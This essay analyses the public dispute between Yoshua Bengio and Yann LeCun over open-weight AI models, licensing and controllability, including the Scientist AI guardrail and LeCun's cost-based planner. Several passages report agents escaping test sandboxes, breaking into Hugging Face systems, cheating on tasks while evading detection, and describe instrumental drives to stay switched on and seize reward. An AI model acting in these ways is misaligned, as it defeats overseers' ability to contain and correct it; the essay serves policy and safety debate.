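# Bengio and LeCun on open AI models and regulation: technical beliefs, values or institutional interests?

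## What Bengio and LeCun want, and what has to be explained

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning. Deep learning means training large neural networks on data, and nearly all of today's AI is based on it. Since 2023, Bengio and LeCun have disagreed publicly about whether developers should release powerful AI models for anyone to download and how far governments should regulate AI development.

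Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, a Montreal AI research institute. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence on AI risks, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design. LeCun is a professor at New York University. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until the end of 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he is the only one of the three prizewinners not deeply worried about the risks of AI.

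### Terms of the dispute

Most of the argument concerns large language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write programs and operate other software. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify it. Publication is hard to undo because the developer cannot recall copies that other people hold, whereas a company that sells access can cut off a customer or withdraw the model. LeCun usually says "open source", which strictly means releasing the code and, on some definitions, the training data as well. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson,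 2026) describes American models as closed and many of the new Chinese ones as having at least open weights.

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, as opposed to one that only answers or predicts. To choose well, an agent has to foresee what its actions will do, and LeCun's term for the part that does this is a world model. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he defines it by its inputs and its output: given the state of the world at time *t* and an action the system imagines taking, a world model predicts the state at time *t* + 1. As a formula,

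*s*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*)),

where *s* is the state, *a* the action and *f* the function that the system has to learn. A system with a good *f* can plan. Its user specifies a desired state, and the system searches for a sequence of actions that, by its own predictions, leads there.

Two kinds of harm come up throughout the dispute, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people using an AI system that works as they wish, such as a terrorist who gets help with a biological weapon. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, recounts that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of other platforms.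 Bengio calls the recent incidents a loss of control. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had badly designed its sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold them.

The worry about misuse applies directly to open weights, because publishing a model gives more people access to it and lets them remove its safeguards. Loss of control, by contrast, can happen inside a company that publishes nothing, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Open weights add to that danger mainly because nobody can switch off every copy.

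### The exchange of October 2023

Bengio came to worry about advanced AI late, and he dates his change of mind to the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. He concluded then that very capable systems that nobody knew how to control were much closer than he had assumed. Within a year, he and LeCun had their first full argument in public, in the comments under a Facebook post.

LeCun, then at Meta, had posted a call for the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers who believed in the power and reliability of AI to speak up. Bengio replied, VentureBeat reported, that researchers still did not know how to design AI that was both powerful and safe, and that safety and governance needed major investment. He also questioned whether it was wise to open-source powerful systems, which he compared to freely handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun answered that engineers should design systems for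 safety instead of imagining catastrophes, that plenty of money was already going into making AI safe, and that the weapons comparison was wrong because the purpose of AI is to enhance human intelligence. When Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, took up the weapons analogy, Bengio agreed with him and added that restricting access to powerful systems could reduce the harm even if it could not eliminate the risk.

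LeCun's reply about the purpose of AI does not really address Bengio's point, which was about what people could do with a powerful system regardless of what its makers intended. *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (Wodecki, 2024) reports a better answer that LeCun gave on a panel in Cannes in February 2024. He granted that any powerful technology can be used for good or bad, and proposed asking whether humanity would be better off with it or without it. On the same panel, Francesca Rossi, who leads AI ethics at IBM, objected that a nuclear weapon is one application of a broader technology, whereas AI has many applications. Both are fair objections to treating AI in general as a weapon. They are weaker against Bengio's proposal, since a country could have all the ordinary uses of AI and still keep the weights of its few most dangerous models private.

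In 2024 Bengio endorsed and LeCun opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. LeCun argued that the bill regulated research and would deter open release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

### What Bengio asks for

Bengio gave the fullest recent outline of his position on 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He argued that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and, separately, safe to deploy. He wants governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and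 nuclear energy, to require liability insurance, and to make companies report every security incident. He also wants international agreements to support these measures. A week earlier, in an AFP interview published by The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he compared the guardrails he wanted to nuclear arms controls.

Bengio also argued that "we need to slow down" in an open letter to researchers in October, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026). He asked safety-minded staff to resign partly because he does not expect sufficient government regulation in time.

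On 13 October 2026 Bengio and Hinton were among more than 400 scientists who signed a letter calling for an international body on AI safety. According to Riehl, the signatories wanted the body to standardize how developers contain AI systems during testing, and to record containment failures and eventually make them public. The press made this sound like a demand for a full regulator, with Reuters (2026) using the word "enforce" in its headline, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has proposed a "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and the release of models, which is closer than the letter to the licensing regime in Bengio's speech.

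Bengio did not mention open weights at the Security Council, and his clearest statement on them is still the one from 2023. His licensing rule would still apply to them. A developer would have to prove that a frontier system was safe to deploy, which is harder for open weights than for a model kept on the company's own servers, because the developer could never recall the weights once released. The rule would not cover smaller models.

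### What LeCun asks for

LeCun had himself addressed the UN Security Council about 18 months before he returned to the UN in June 2026 with much the same message. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) gives a transcript of the June speech. LeCun expects nearly all of people's interactions with information to go through AI assistants, and he thinks it would be dangerous for democracy and cultural diversity if a handful of American and Chinese companies owned them all. He wants an open model that anyone can adapt, and he is promoting Project Tapestry, in which participants around the world would train a shared model by exchanging parameters while keeping their own data local.

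In the same speech, LeCun said that people in industry and academia had greatly overstated the dangers of misuse, and he likened limits on access to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century. He objects to limits on access to closed models too. When the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, he protested, although he is a harsh critic of the company. Kitson quotes him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no".

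LeCun accepts some regulation. At Cannes in 2024 he had no objection to rules for products and deployments, but he opposed rules for research. In Seoul on 12 October 2026 he said that with proper safety standards AI development would be safer than building jet aircraft, according to Park Ji-eun's (박지은, 2026) report for a Korean news site, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. At the same event he rejected calls for a slowdown and dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. In the conversation with Manyika, he even allowed that one could raise the threshold for publishing research for reasons of safety or geopolitics, but he thinks that whoever does so will progress more slowly.

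The two programmes conflict most clearly over training. Bengio wants developers to prove a frontier system safe before they train it. Under LeCun's division between research and products, most training counts as research, so a regulator would have no say until there was a product. The division is less helpful with open weights, because a published frontier model is both a research result that other scientists can study and a finished tool that anyone can use the same day.

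Each man also tends to argue against a broader target than the other's actual position. LeCun told his UN audience that people who think AI is intrinsically dangerous conclude that open-source AI "should be banned", and at a Paris trade fair that month he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying for such a ban, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Bengio has proposed limits on the most powerful systems that fall well short of a ban, though the cost of licences and insurance could still keep small open developers away from the frontier. Bengio speaks of companies "taking reckless risks with humanity's fate", but LeCun is not defending those companies.

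### Where they agree

LeCun told Manyika there was "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but he thinks it will take much longer than the two or three years some companies suggest. So he and Bengio both expect human-level AI but disagree about when it will arrive.

They also agree that today's systems have serious gaps, though they stress different ones. LeCun points out that there are still no robots that can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and no fully self-driving cars that learn the task in a few hours as a teenager does. Bengio objects that developers cannot make capable systems reliably follow instructions. Their concerns overlap, however. In *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, Nam (2026) reports that LeCun asked in Seoul how anyone could make sure that a system would act safely if it could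 not predict the consequences of its own actions. Bengio shares this doubt about the agents companies are selling now. Each man is working on a replacement. LeCun's objective-driven AI would plan with a world model under built-in guardrails, while Bengio's Scientist AI would estimate what is true and pursue no goals.

Neither Bengio nor LeCun wants a few companies to control AI. Bengio lists concentration of power among his three global threats and complained at the Security Council that a small group in a handful of countries was making the decisions. LeCun sees "a big arrogance and superiority complex" in the idea that only a few people are fit to control the technology.

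### Four candidate explanations

LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible, and Bengio does not trust the large companies to look after everyone else, so their disagreement must come from something else. Four explanations remain, and more than one may be true. They may hold different beliefs about controllability, meaning whether people can reliably make an AI system do what they intend and stop it when it does not. They may differ in risk tolerance, so that one accepts a chance of catastrophe that the other does not. They may disagree about who should hold power over AI, with LeCun more afraid of gatekeepers and Bengio more afraid of what happens without them. Or their positions may reflect institutional interests, meaning what their employers, companies, investors or donors stand to gain.

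Both men usually argue as if their technical beliefs about AI were enough to determine their policies. That would be true only if anyone who held the same beliefs would be led to the same policies, whatever their values and whoever employed them. We can test this by keeping the belief fixed and changing the person. Suppose everyone were certain that publishing a particular model would let a small group kill a million people. Almost nobody would publish it, whether they worked for Meta or for a charity. Now suppose everyone agreed that the chance was one in a thousand. Some people would still refuse to publish the model, while others would publish it because they thought a monopoly on AI was the more likely disaster. They all hold the same belief about the model's risk, so something else must explain their different choices.

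Strictly speaking, no policy follows from a technical belief alone. Even a prediction of mass death justifies a prohibition only if one also believes that mass death is bad. The test is useful only if we apply it to values that people in the dispute actually hold.

Bengio's open letter contains a real case of this kind. He writes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, gave speeches at the Security Council "very similar" to his own, and he acknowledges that they too ask for regulation. Yet they continue to build frontier models, and he has asked their staff to leave. If Altman and Amodei believe what they said, a belief in catastrophic risk can lead people with quite different employers to call for regulation while they still disagree sharply about whether to keep building in the meantime.

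## The case that beliefs about controlling AI explain the split

Altman and Amodei share much of Bengio's fear and still build frontier models, so fear alone does not determine which policy someone supports. But beliefs about control could still explain most of the disagreement between Bengio and LeCun. Each has a detailed argument about whether advanced AI will do what people intend, and each is building a system based on his own argument. If those arguments determine their policies, either man would change his position on licences, which Bengio wants and LeCun does not, once he accepted the other's argument.

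### Why Bengio expects control to fail

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio argues that nobody can fully specify what an AI must not do. Developers therefore give it an approximate safety specification, *S*, and someone then sets it a goal, *G*. If the system can easily reach *G* while respecting every interpretation of *S*, there is no problem. If doing both is hard, the system has to search for a way, and a strong search is likely to find an interpretation that follows the letter of *S* but defeats its purpose. Corporate lawyers find similar loopholes in the law, and legislators keep patching them. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to patch *S* against a system smarter than the best legal team.

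*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a more careful specification would not solve this, because closing every loophole might require spelling out an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. The paper's example is an AI told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases, which could bring it to zero by eliminating all life. A developer would forbid that, but would still have to anticipate every other loophole. Loopholes also matter more as systems improve, because better optimisers find some that weaker ones miss.

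Even a flawless specification could fail, because developers train goals into a model instead of writing them in directly. They often use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it earns more of some reward. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which an agent learned to play a video game where it was rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. The reward had been correct, but the agent had learned a different goal that fit the training data equally well.

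Some goals could also arise, without any malice, as means to others. An agent cannot finish its task if it is switched off, so staying on is useful for almost any task, as are money, knowledge and influence over the people in charge. A system that seeks reward could also seize the mechanism that issues it and then stop anyone from taking it back. Bengio thinks that language models may also pick up a drive to survive from the human writing they learn to imitate. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he pointed to recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection.

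The argument shows well why developers cannot offer a guarantee, but it does not establish how often things will go wrong. People live with imperfect laws and contracts, and most companies do not exploit every loophole to disastrous effect. Bengio answers that people bargain with rivals of roughly their own intelligence and can correct their mistakes, and that both conditions may fail with a much more capable machine. He and his colleagues describe the likelihood of catastrophe as unknown.

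### How Scientist AI should avoid the problem

Bengio's remedy is to build AI without goals. The Scientist AI that he and his colleagues proposed in 2025 has one part that generates theories to explain its data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could help human scientists, but its most immediate use is as a guardrail for other systems. When an untrusted agent proposes an action, such as a software patch in an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the Scientist AI forecasts the consequences, and ordinary software blocks the action if the risk of harm is too high.

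The guardrail also partly addresses the loophole problem. It checks each action against various interpretations of the safety specification and blocks the action if the probability of violating any plausible interpretation exceeds a set threshold. The specification can therefore stay vague, as long as the interpretations checked include what people meant. However, a cautious guardrail will sometimes block useful actions.

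All this depends on the predictor having no hidden goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out conditions under which they think it would have none. They begin with the training data. A language model learns to continue human text, so it learns to write what people would write, including lies. The predictor would instead receive most texts as records that somebody said something. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio gave the example of a job candidate who tells an interviewer "I agree with you". The candidate may only want the job, but certainly said it. The predictor learns from that fact and has to estimate separately whether the candidate really agrees. Developers would enter as plain facts only things like direct measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running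 a program.

The predictor then learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability a statement should have given the prior assumptions and all the data. Its training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it uses only a fixed dataset and the prior assumptions, and never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. The rule excludes the usual kind of reinforcement learning. Without this rule, a system that forecast elections might learn to publish forecasts that caused the results they predicted.

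When someone puts the predictor to use, the guardrail compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. It measures both in log-odds, where the log-odds of an event with probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if

log-odds(harm if it answers) − log-odds(harm if it withholds) > *α*,

where *α* is a threshold that people choose. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 without the answer and 1 in 100 with it, the difference is about 4.6 in natural logarithms, and any *α* below that blocks the answer.

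The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even from behind its guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Among all the predictors that training could start from, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones at any given score on the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. With invented values of one in a billion for *R* and 1,000 for *C*, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

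Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because the harms they have in mind would require the predictor to underestimate danger many times, in ways that all served one plan. They argue that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards such coordinated errors. They prove the inequality under stated assumptions but argue only informally that *C* and *R* are small, and the safety result depends on that. The obvious objection is that a hidden optimiser inside the neural network could coordinate the errors. They reply that it would either show up in the explanations the system has to give or make the predictor less accurate, which training penalises. They concede that they have not fully solved the problem of getting a model to reveal everything it knows.

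Nobody has built a frontier-scale Scientist AI. The paper states what relabelling the data must achieve but doesn't give a finished method. Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in April 2026 that LawZero still needed more engineers and computing power. It planned to train small models in the new way and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. A frontier-scale version would cost billions of dollars.

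### LeCun's objective-driven AI

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun asked how an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours when machines need enormous numbers of trials. His answer was that people already have a world model, learned mostly by watching. In his view, language models do not get one from predicting text, and the method does not carry over to video because so much of what a camera records is unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. His company, AMI Labs, is developing models that predict an abstract representation of a scene and ignore such details. LeCun wrote in 2022 that designing and training world models was arguably the main obstacle to real progress in AI "over the next decades". If he is right, making language models bigger will not produce human-level AI, and there is time to design the systems that will.

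His case for safety comes from the way such a system would choose what to do. It estimates the present state of the world and proposes a sequence of actions. Its world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores each of them. The system revises the sequence until it can no longer lower the total, carries out the first action or two, and starts again. For a plan that runs until time *T*, the total is

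*F* = *C*(*s*(1)) + *C*(*s*(2)) + … + *C*(*s*(*T*)),

and the cost of each state has two parts:

*C*(*s*) = *IC*(*s*) + *TC*(*s*).

The intrinsic cost, *IC*, is a weighted sum of terms that engineers write by hand. A robot might have terms for damage to itself, a low battery, being close to a fire, or the pain of people around it. *TC* is a learned estimate of future intrinsic cost. LeCun wrote that the intrinsic cost must not be open to learning or outside modification, to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

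A language model's good behaviour comes largely from fine-tuning, a later round of training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that future systems should instead be "controllable and safe by design". An unusual request may get around a fine-tuned model's tendency to refuse. LeCun's planner would check every plan against its guardrails before acting, which would be a considerable advantage if the design works. AMI Labs makes the same promise today, saying its systems will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails".

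The 2022 design does not quite deliver that. It adds its cost terms together, so a gain on one can offset a penalty on another. If knocking into a pedestrian adds 4 units of cost but lets a robot arrive sooner, which saves 10, the plan with the lowest total cost is to knock into the pedestrian. A real guardrail has to be a constraint, so that the planner rejects any plan it expects to break the rule, however good the plan is otherwise. The design also lets another module change the weights on the intrinsic terms from task to task, and a fixed term has almost no effect if its weight is close to zero. For practised skills, the system can act by reflex, without consulting the world model or the cost. LeCun could fix all three faults with hard constraints that also covered the reflexes, though this would probably make the system slower.

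Bengio's loophole argument is harder to answer. LeCun's planner searches for the best way to achieve the task (*G*, in Bengio's terms) within the guardrail (*S*). A rule that limits how hard a robot may push a person doesn't stop it from locking the person in. The planner also checks its own predictions against the guardrail, so a search through many plans will tend to favour those whose dangers the world model has missed. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* makes a similar criticism: LeCun's design might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard and open technical problem with the intrinsic cost.

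LeCun compares AI with jet aircraft, which engineers made very safe without ever writing a complete specification of a safe aircraft. They built aircraft, tested them and corrected the faults. This method works when faults show up early and people can still learn from an accident after it happens. Bengio fears that a sufficiently capable AI system could behave well in every test and then cause a disaster that nobody could correct.

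The two designs have nonetheless become more similar. Bengio told Wiblin that he was now extending Scientist AI to agents. The system would choose actions by using the honest predictor to estimate how likely each was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. This resembles LeCun's planner, since both would use a learned model to predict an action's consequences and would reject actions that look harmful. Bengio's main worry is whether the predictor is honest, rather than LeCun's concern about whether it understands the physical world at all.

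Both men think that people can build controllable AI, and neither thinks that the companies' present methods will produce it. If controllability alone determined policy, LeCun should want limits on today's language-model agents, because he says they cannot foresee the results of what they do. He opposes such limits because he thinks these systems are much less capable than their makers claim, so his opposition depends more on his belief about capability than on his belief about control.

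### From control to policy

Someone who has decided whether people can control AI must still answer several other questions to arrive at a rule about releasing models, and some of those questions have nothing to do with computer science.

| Question | Kind of question | Answer that favours restricting release |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will dangerous capabilities arrive? | Technical forecast | Before defences and rules are ready |
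| Can people control the system? | Technical | "No", or "yes, and so can anyone who downloads it" |
| Does attack or defence gain more? | Partly technical, partly about how fast institutions react | Attack |
| Can a developer undo a release? | Technical | No |
| What does regulation do to competition? | Economic and political | It leaves enough competitors |
| How should one weigh the outcomes? | A matter of values | Preventing a catastrophe is worth what restriction costs |

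Bengio said in 2023 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had cut his estimate for superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. LeCun expects a longer wait than the companies do. But he could be right about human-level AI and still be wrong about danger, because a system can do great damage with one skill. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers. LeCun's case against language models therefore does not settle the question of misuse. To answer it, he needs his separate claim that people have overstated the dangers.

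In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio combined several of the technical questions in one formula. He asked experts to put a probability on each of four statements, assuming that regulation stays as it is:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
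- *C*: if so, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: even if *B* or *C* happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

*P*(*A*) × [1 − (1 − *P*(*B*)) × (1 − *P*(*C*))] × (1 − *P*(*D*)).

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens, if they are independent. If all four probabilities are 50%, as an illustration, the risk is about 19%. If engineers then solve the control problem completely, *P*(*C*) is zero, but the risk falls only to 12.5% because people can still misuse the system on purpose. If some malicious person is certain to get hold of the system, *P*(*B*) is 1. The brackets then equal 1 whatever the value of *P*(*C*), so solving the control problem does not reduce the risk.

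The formula also shows why the number of people with access matters so much to Bengio. If each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a catastrophic instruction, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.1% among 1,000 people and about 63% among a million. Bengio noted that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by nearly as much. LeCun can accept this arithmetic and still argue that *A* is improbable within ten years, or that *D* is likely.

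*D* concerns the balance between attack and defence. One argument for open release is that good people outnumber bad ones, so the good people's AI systems would win. Bengio replied in 2024 that outnumbering attackers does not help if they can choose a weapon that favours attack, with engineered pathogens as his main example. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is less worried. It puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones and argues that this lead would give people time to find out what was coming and prepare.

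How much a head start helps depends on the threat. Six months is a long time for a software company to repair its code, but a short time to make a vaccine. Bengio and colleagues expect that a vaccine would take months or years to develop, test and produce even with AI's help, with clinical trials and manufacturing as the slowest steps. An open model could therefore pose an acceptable hacking risk but still be too dangerous because of the information it can provide about viruses.

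Nobody seriously disputes that release is permanent. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) states that "release is irreversible", although the company publishes open-weight models itself. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, adds that downloaded models come without the filters that closed services use, and that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. Bengio worries that a developer cannot repair a published model when someone later discovers a weakness, or a dangerous ability that fine-tuning brings out. Developers have a reason to wait when in doubt, because they can publish a model later but cannot withdraw it once it is out. Waiting also has drawbacks, including the loss of research that outsiders could have done in the meantime.

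The irreversibility of open release also counts against LeCun's best reply to the loophole argument, which is that AI will become safe as aircraft did, through repeated correction. That requires developers to be able to correct faults. They can publish an improved version of an open model, but the faulty version stays in circulation, and the people most likely to keep using it are those who find the fault useful.

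Bengio and LeCun could agree on every technical point above and still disagree about whether regulation would protect the public or merely the largest companies, which is a question about markets and politics. They could also still disagree about how much risk to accept for a given benefit, which is a question of values.

### What control implies for open weights

If LeCun succeeds and AI becomes fully controllable, a model will do what its owner wants, and if anyone can download it, some owners will be criminals. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that an AI aligned with its user's goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, although in principle a technique need not do so. Success in controlling AI can therefore strengthen the case for restricting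 it.

LeCun's guardrails would stop the criminal if the system could be reached only through its maker. His 2022 design requires that nobody can modify the intrinsic cost from outside, but someone who has the whole system on a private computer can edit any part of it. The guardrails are then "immutable" only in the sense that the system cannot unlearn them, and the owner can still delete them. AMI Labs also promises to work with the research community through open source. LeCun would have to find a way to lock the guardrails into software that anyone can rewrite, or accept that open release depends on misuse of his systems being rare or easy to defend against.

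Bengio's own design has the same weakness. He and his colleagues warned in 2025 that a bad actor could turn a Scientist AI into an agent without safeguards by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out its answer and feeding back the result. Their 2026 safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse. Even a Scientist AI that worked perfectly would be unsafe to publish if people could use it to learn how to make a weapon.

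If Bengio's fears are right and nobody can control the most capable systems, keeping their weights secret does not make them safe. Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, call the AI that companies develop and use internally, often in secret, a serious threat to society. Astral Codex Ten makes much the same point from a more neutral position on open weights: since nobody knows how to align AI, the big companies do not have it under control either. Publishing an uncontrollable model would make matters worse, but the main conclusion is that developers should not build it until they can show that it is safe, a rule Bengio wants regulators to enforce.

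Beliefs about whether AI can be controlled bear much more directly on whether to build a system than on whether to publish it. They explain fairly well why Bengio wants approval required before training and LeCun wants research left unregulated. They explain the dispute over open weights less well, since that depends on how much harm a malicious person could do with the model.

Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that he now saw a path to avoiding unintended loss of control, and that he thought an AI-powered dictatorship was probably the more likely catastrophe. Although he had become more optimistic about control, he still wanted international agreements. This is an imperfect test of whether his beliefs about control explain his position, because his optimism concerned a design that nobody had yet built at scale, while companies were selling agents of the kind he distrusts. But he also gave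 a reason for agreements that would still apply if his design were completed: someone could remove the guardrails or use an obedient AI to seize power.

### Bengio's conditional view of open weights

Bengio has never opposed open weights in general. In his 2023 FAQ, he wanted to limit access only to superhuman systems whose safety nobody had demonstrated. A year later, he conceded that open release was then plausibly doing more good than harm to safety, because it let academics study the models and the models did not yet seem powerful enough to be catastrophic in the wrong hands. He added that the balance could change as capabilities approached human level, and asked whether anyone would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus.

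His reasoning has not changed since then, but the facts now worry him more. In the 2025 talk he said open-weight models have real advantages because they speed up research, including his own group's safety work, and spread power. He warned that nobody could keep bad actors from using the more capable ones, and said that very powerful models were not yet publicly available. A paper from that September, which FAR.AI's page on Bengio lists among his publications, describes 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models and says these models have "unique advantages and risks". LawZero also plans to fine-tune existing open-weight models in its experiments.

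By April 2026 Bengio sounded much more alarmed. He told Nolan that China's rapidly improving open models could ultimately be more dangerous than Mythos, because users can remove the safeguards, and that publishing models skilled at finding software flaws could hand powerful cyber weapons to bad actors. He also had doubts about ordinary open-source software, since AI can now search public code for weaknesses much faster than people can. He still said that openness had democratic benefits. He had revised his 2024 judgement of how the benefits and risks of openness balanced, or would soon balance, but he still held that release should depend on what a model can do.

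This is the best evidence that technical beliefs affect Bengio's policy views. When he raised his estimate of what models could do, he became less supportive of releasing them, as his own rule required. However, the belief that changed his position was about capability and misuse, and he became more worried about open weights over the same period that he became more hopeful about control.

Others who are friendlier to open release have adopted similar rules. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines Lab wants to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" after asking whether the model is safe and whether the rest of the world is ready for it. It also wants to release in stages so that defenders have time to prepare. Bengio could accept most of that, but he and the company would still have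 to agree on how much evidence is enough and how large a remaining risk of disaster is acceptable.

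## How risk tolerance can turn the same beliefs into opposite policies

Two people can read the same safety tests, agree that publishing a model carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, and still disagree about whether to publish it, because one tolerates more risk than the other. If Bengio and LeCun differed only in risk tolerance, better evidence about AI might never resolve their disagreement.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

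A simple rule shows how this can happen. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without some restriction, such as a licensing system. Let *r* be the share of that probability the restriction removes, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of the restriction. Without the restriction, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, but society also pays *C*. The restriction is worthwhile if

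*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the threshold probability, above which a person's own valuations favour restriction:

threshold probability = *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm (*L*) and licences would remove a fifth of the risk (*r*), so *r* × *L* is 200. Anna thinks licences would be a moderate nuisance and sets their harm (*C*) at 4, so she supports them if the probability of catastrophe (*p*) is above 2%. Tom thinks they would cripple open research and leave AI to a few companies, so he sets *C* at 30 and his threshold is 15%. If both believe that *p* is 5%, they expect licences to prevent 10 units of harm on average. That is more than Anna's 4 but less than Tom's 30, so Anna supports licences and Tom opposes them.

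| Probability of catastrophe | Expected saving from licences | Anna (*C* = 4) | Tom (*C* = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | Opposes | Opposes |
| 5% | 10 | Supports | Opposes |
| 20% | 40 | Supports | Supports |

Someone's policy position shows only which side of the threshold they are on. Tom may oppose licences because he thinks catastrophe is nearly impossible, or because he thinks it is quite likely but too expensive to prevent in this way. The same is true of large groups. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, but we can't tell from that result alone how likely they think a disaster is.

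At an estimated risk of 0.01%, even Anna opposes licences, although she thinks they would do little harm. An estimate near zero is therefore enough to explain LeCun's policy, without assuming that he is unusually reckless. At 5%, whether to support a restriction also depends on how much harm it would do and how much that harm matters.

Some of the difference between Anna and Tom is factual. Whether licences would cripple open research depends on how research works, and *r* depends on whether developers in other countries would carry on regardless. Values matter when people compare the losses, such as slower science against a smaller chance of mass death. Bengio argued in 2024 that slowing down might mean finding the cure for cancer "a bit later", so he counts much of the loss as delay. LeCun expects restrictions to hold back science for everyone and put a few companies in charge of it. Bengio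 and LeCun could therefore disagree about *C* even if they had the same values.

### The two men's estimates

In July 2023 Bengio told an Australian radio programme that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. He started from a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade. He thought it more likely than not that AI, or people using it, would then attack humanity on a large scale, and he gave people perhaps a 50% chance of holding off such attacks. Multiplying these three probabilities gives 20% if the second is 80%.

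In 2024, LeCun put the chance that AI will cause human extinction below 0.01%, and he called it less likely than an asteroid wiping everyone out. Forlini reports that in October 2026 he was still not worried "at all" about extinction. The "zero concerns" in the article's headline referred, in the interview, to the recent incidents with rogue agents.

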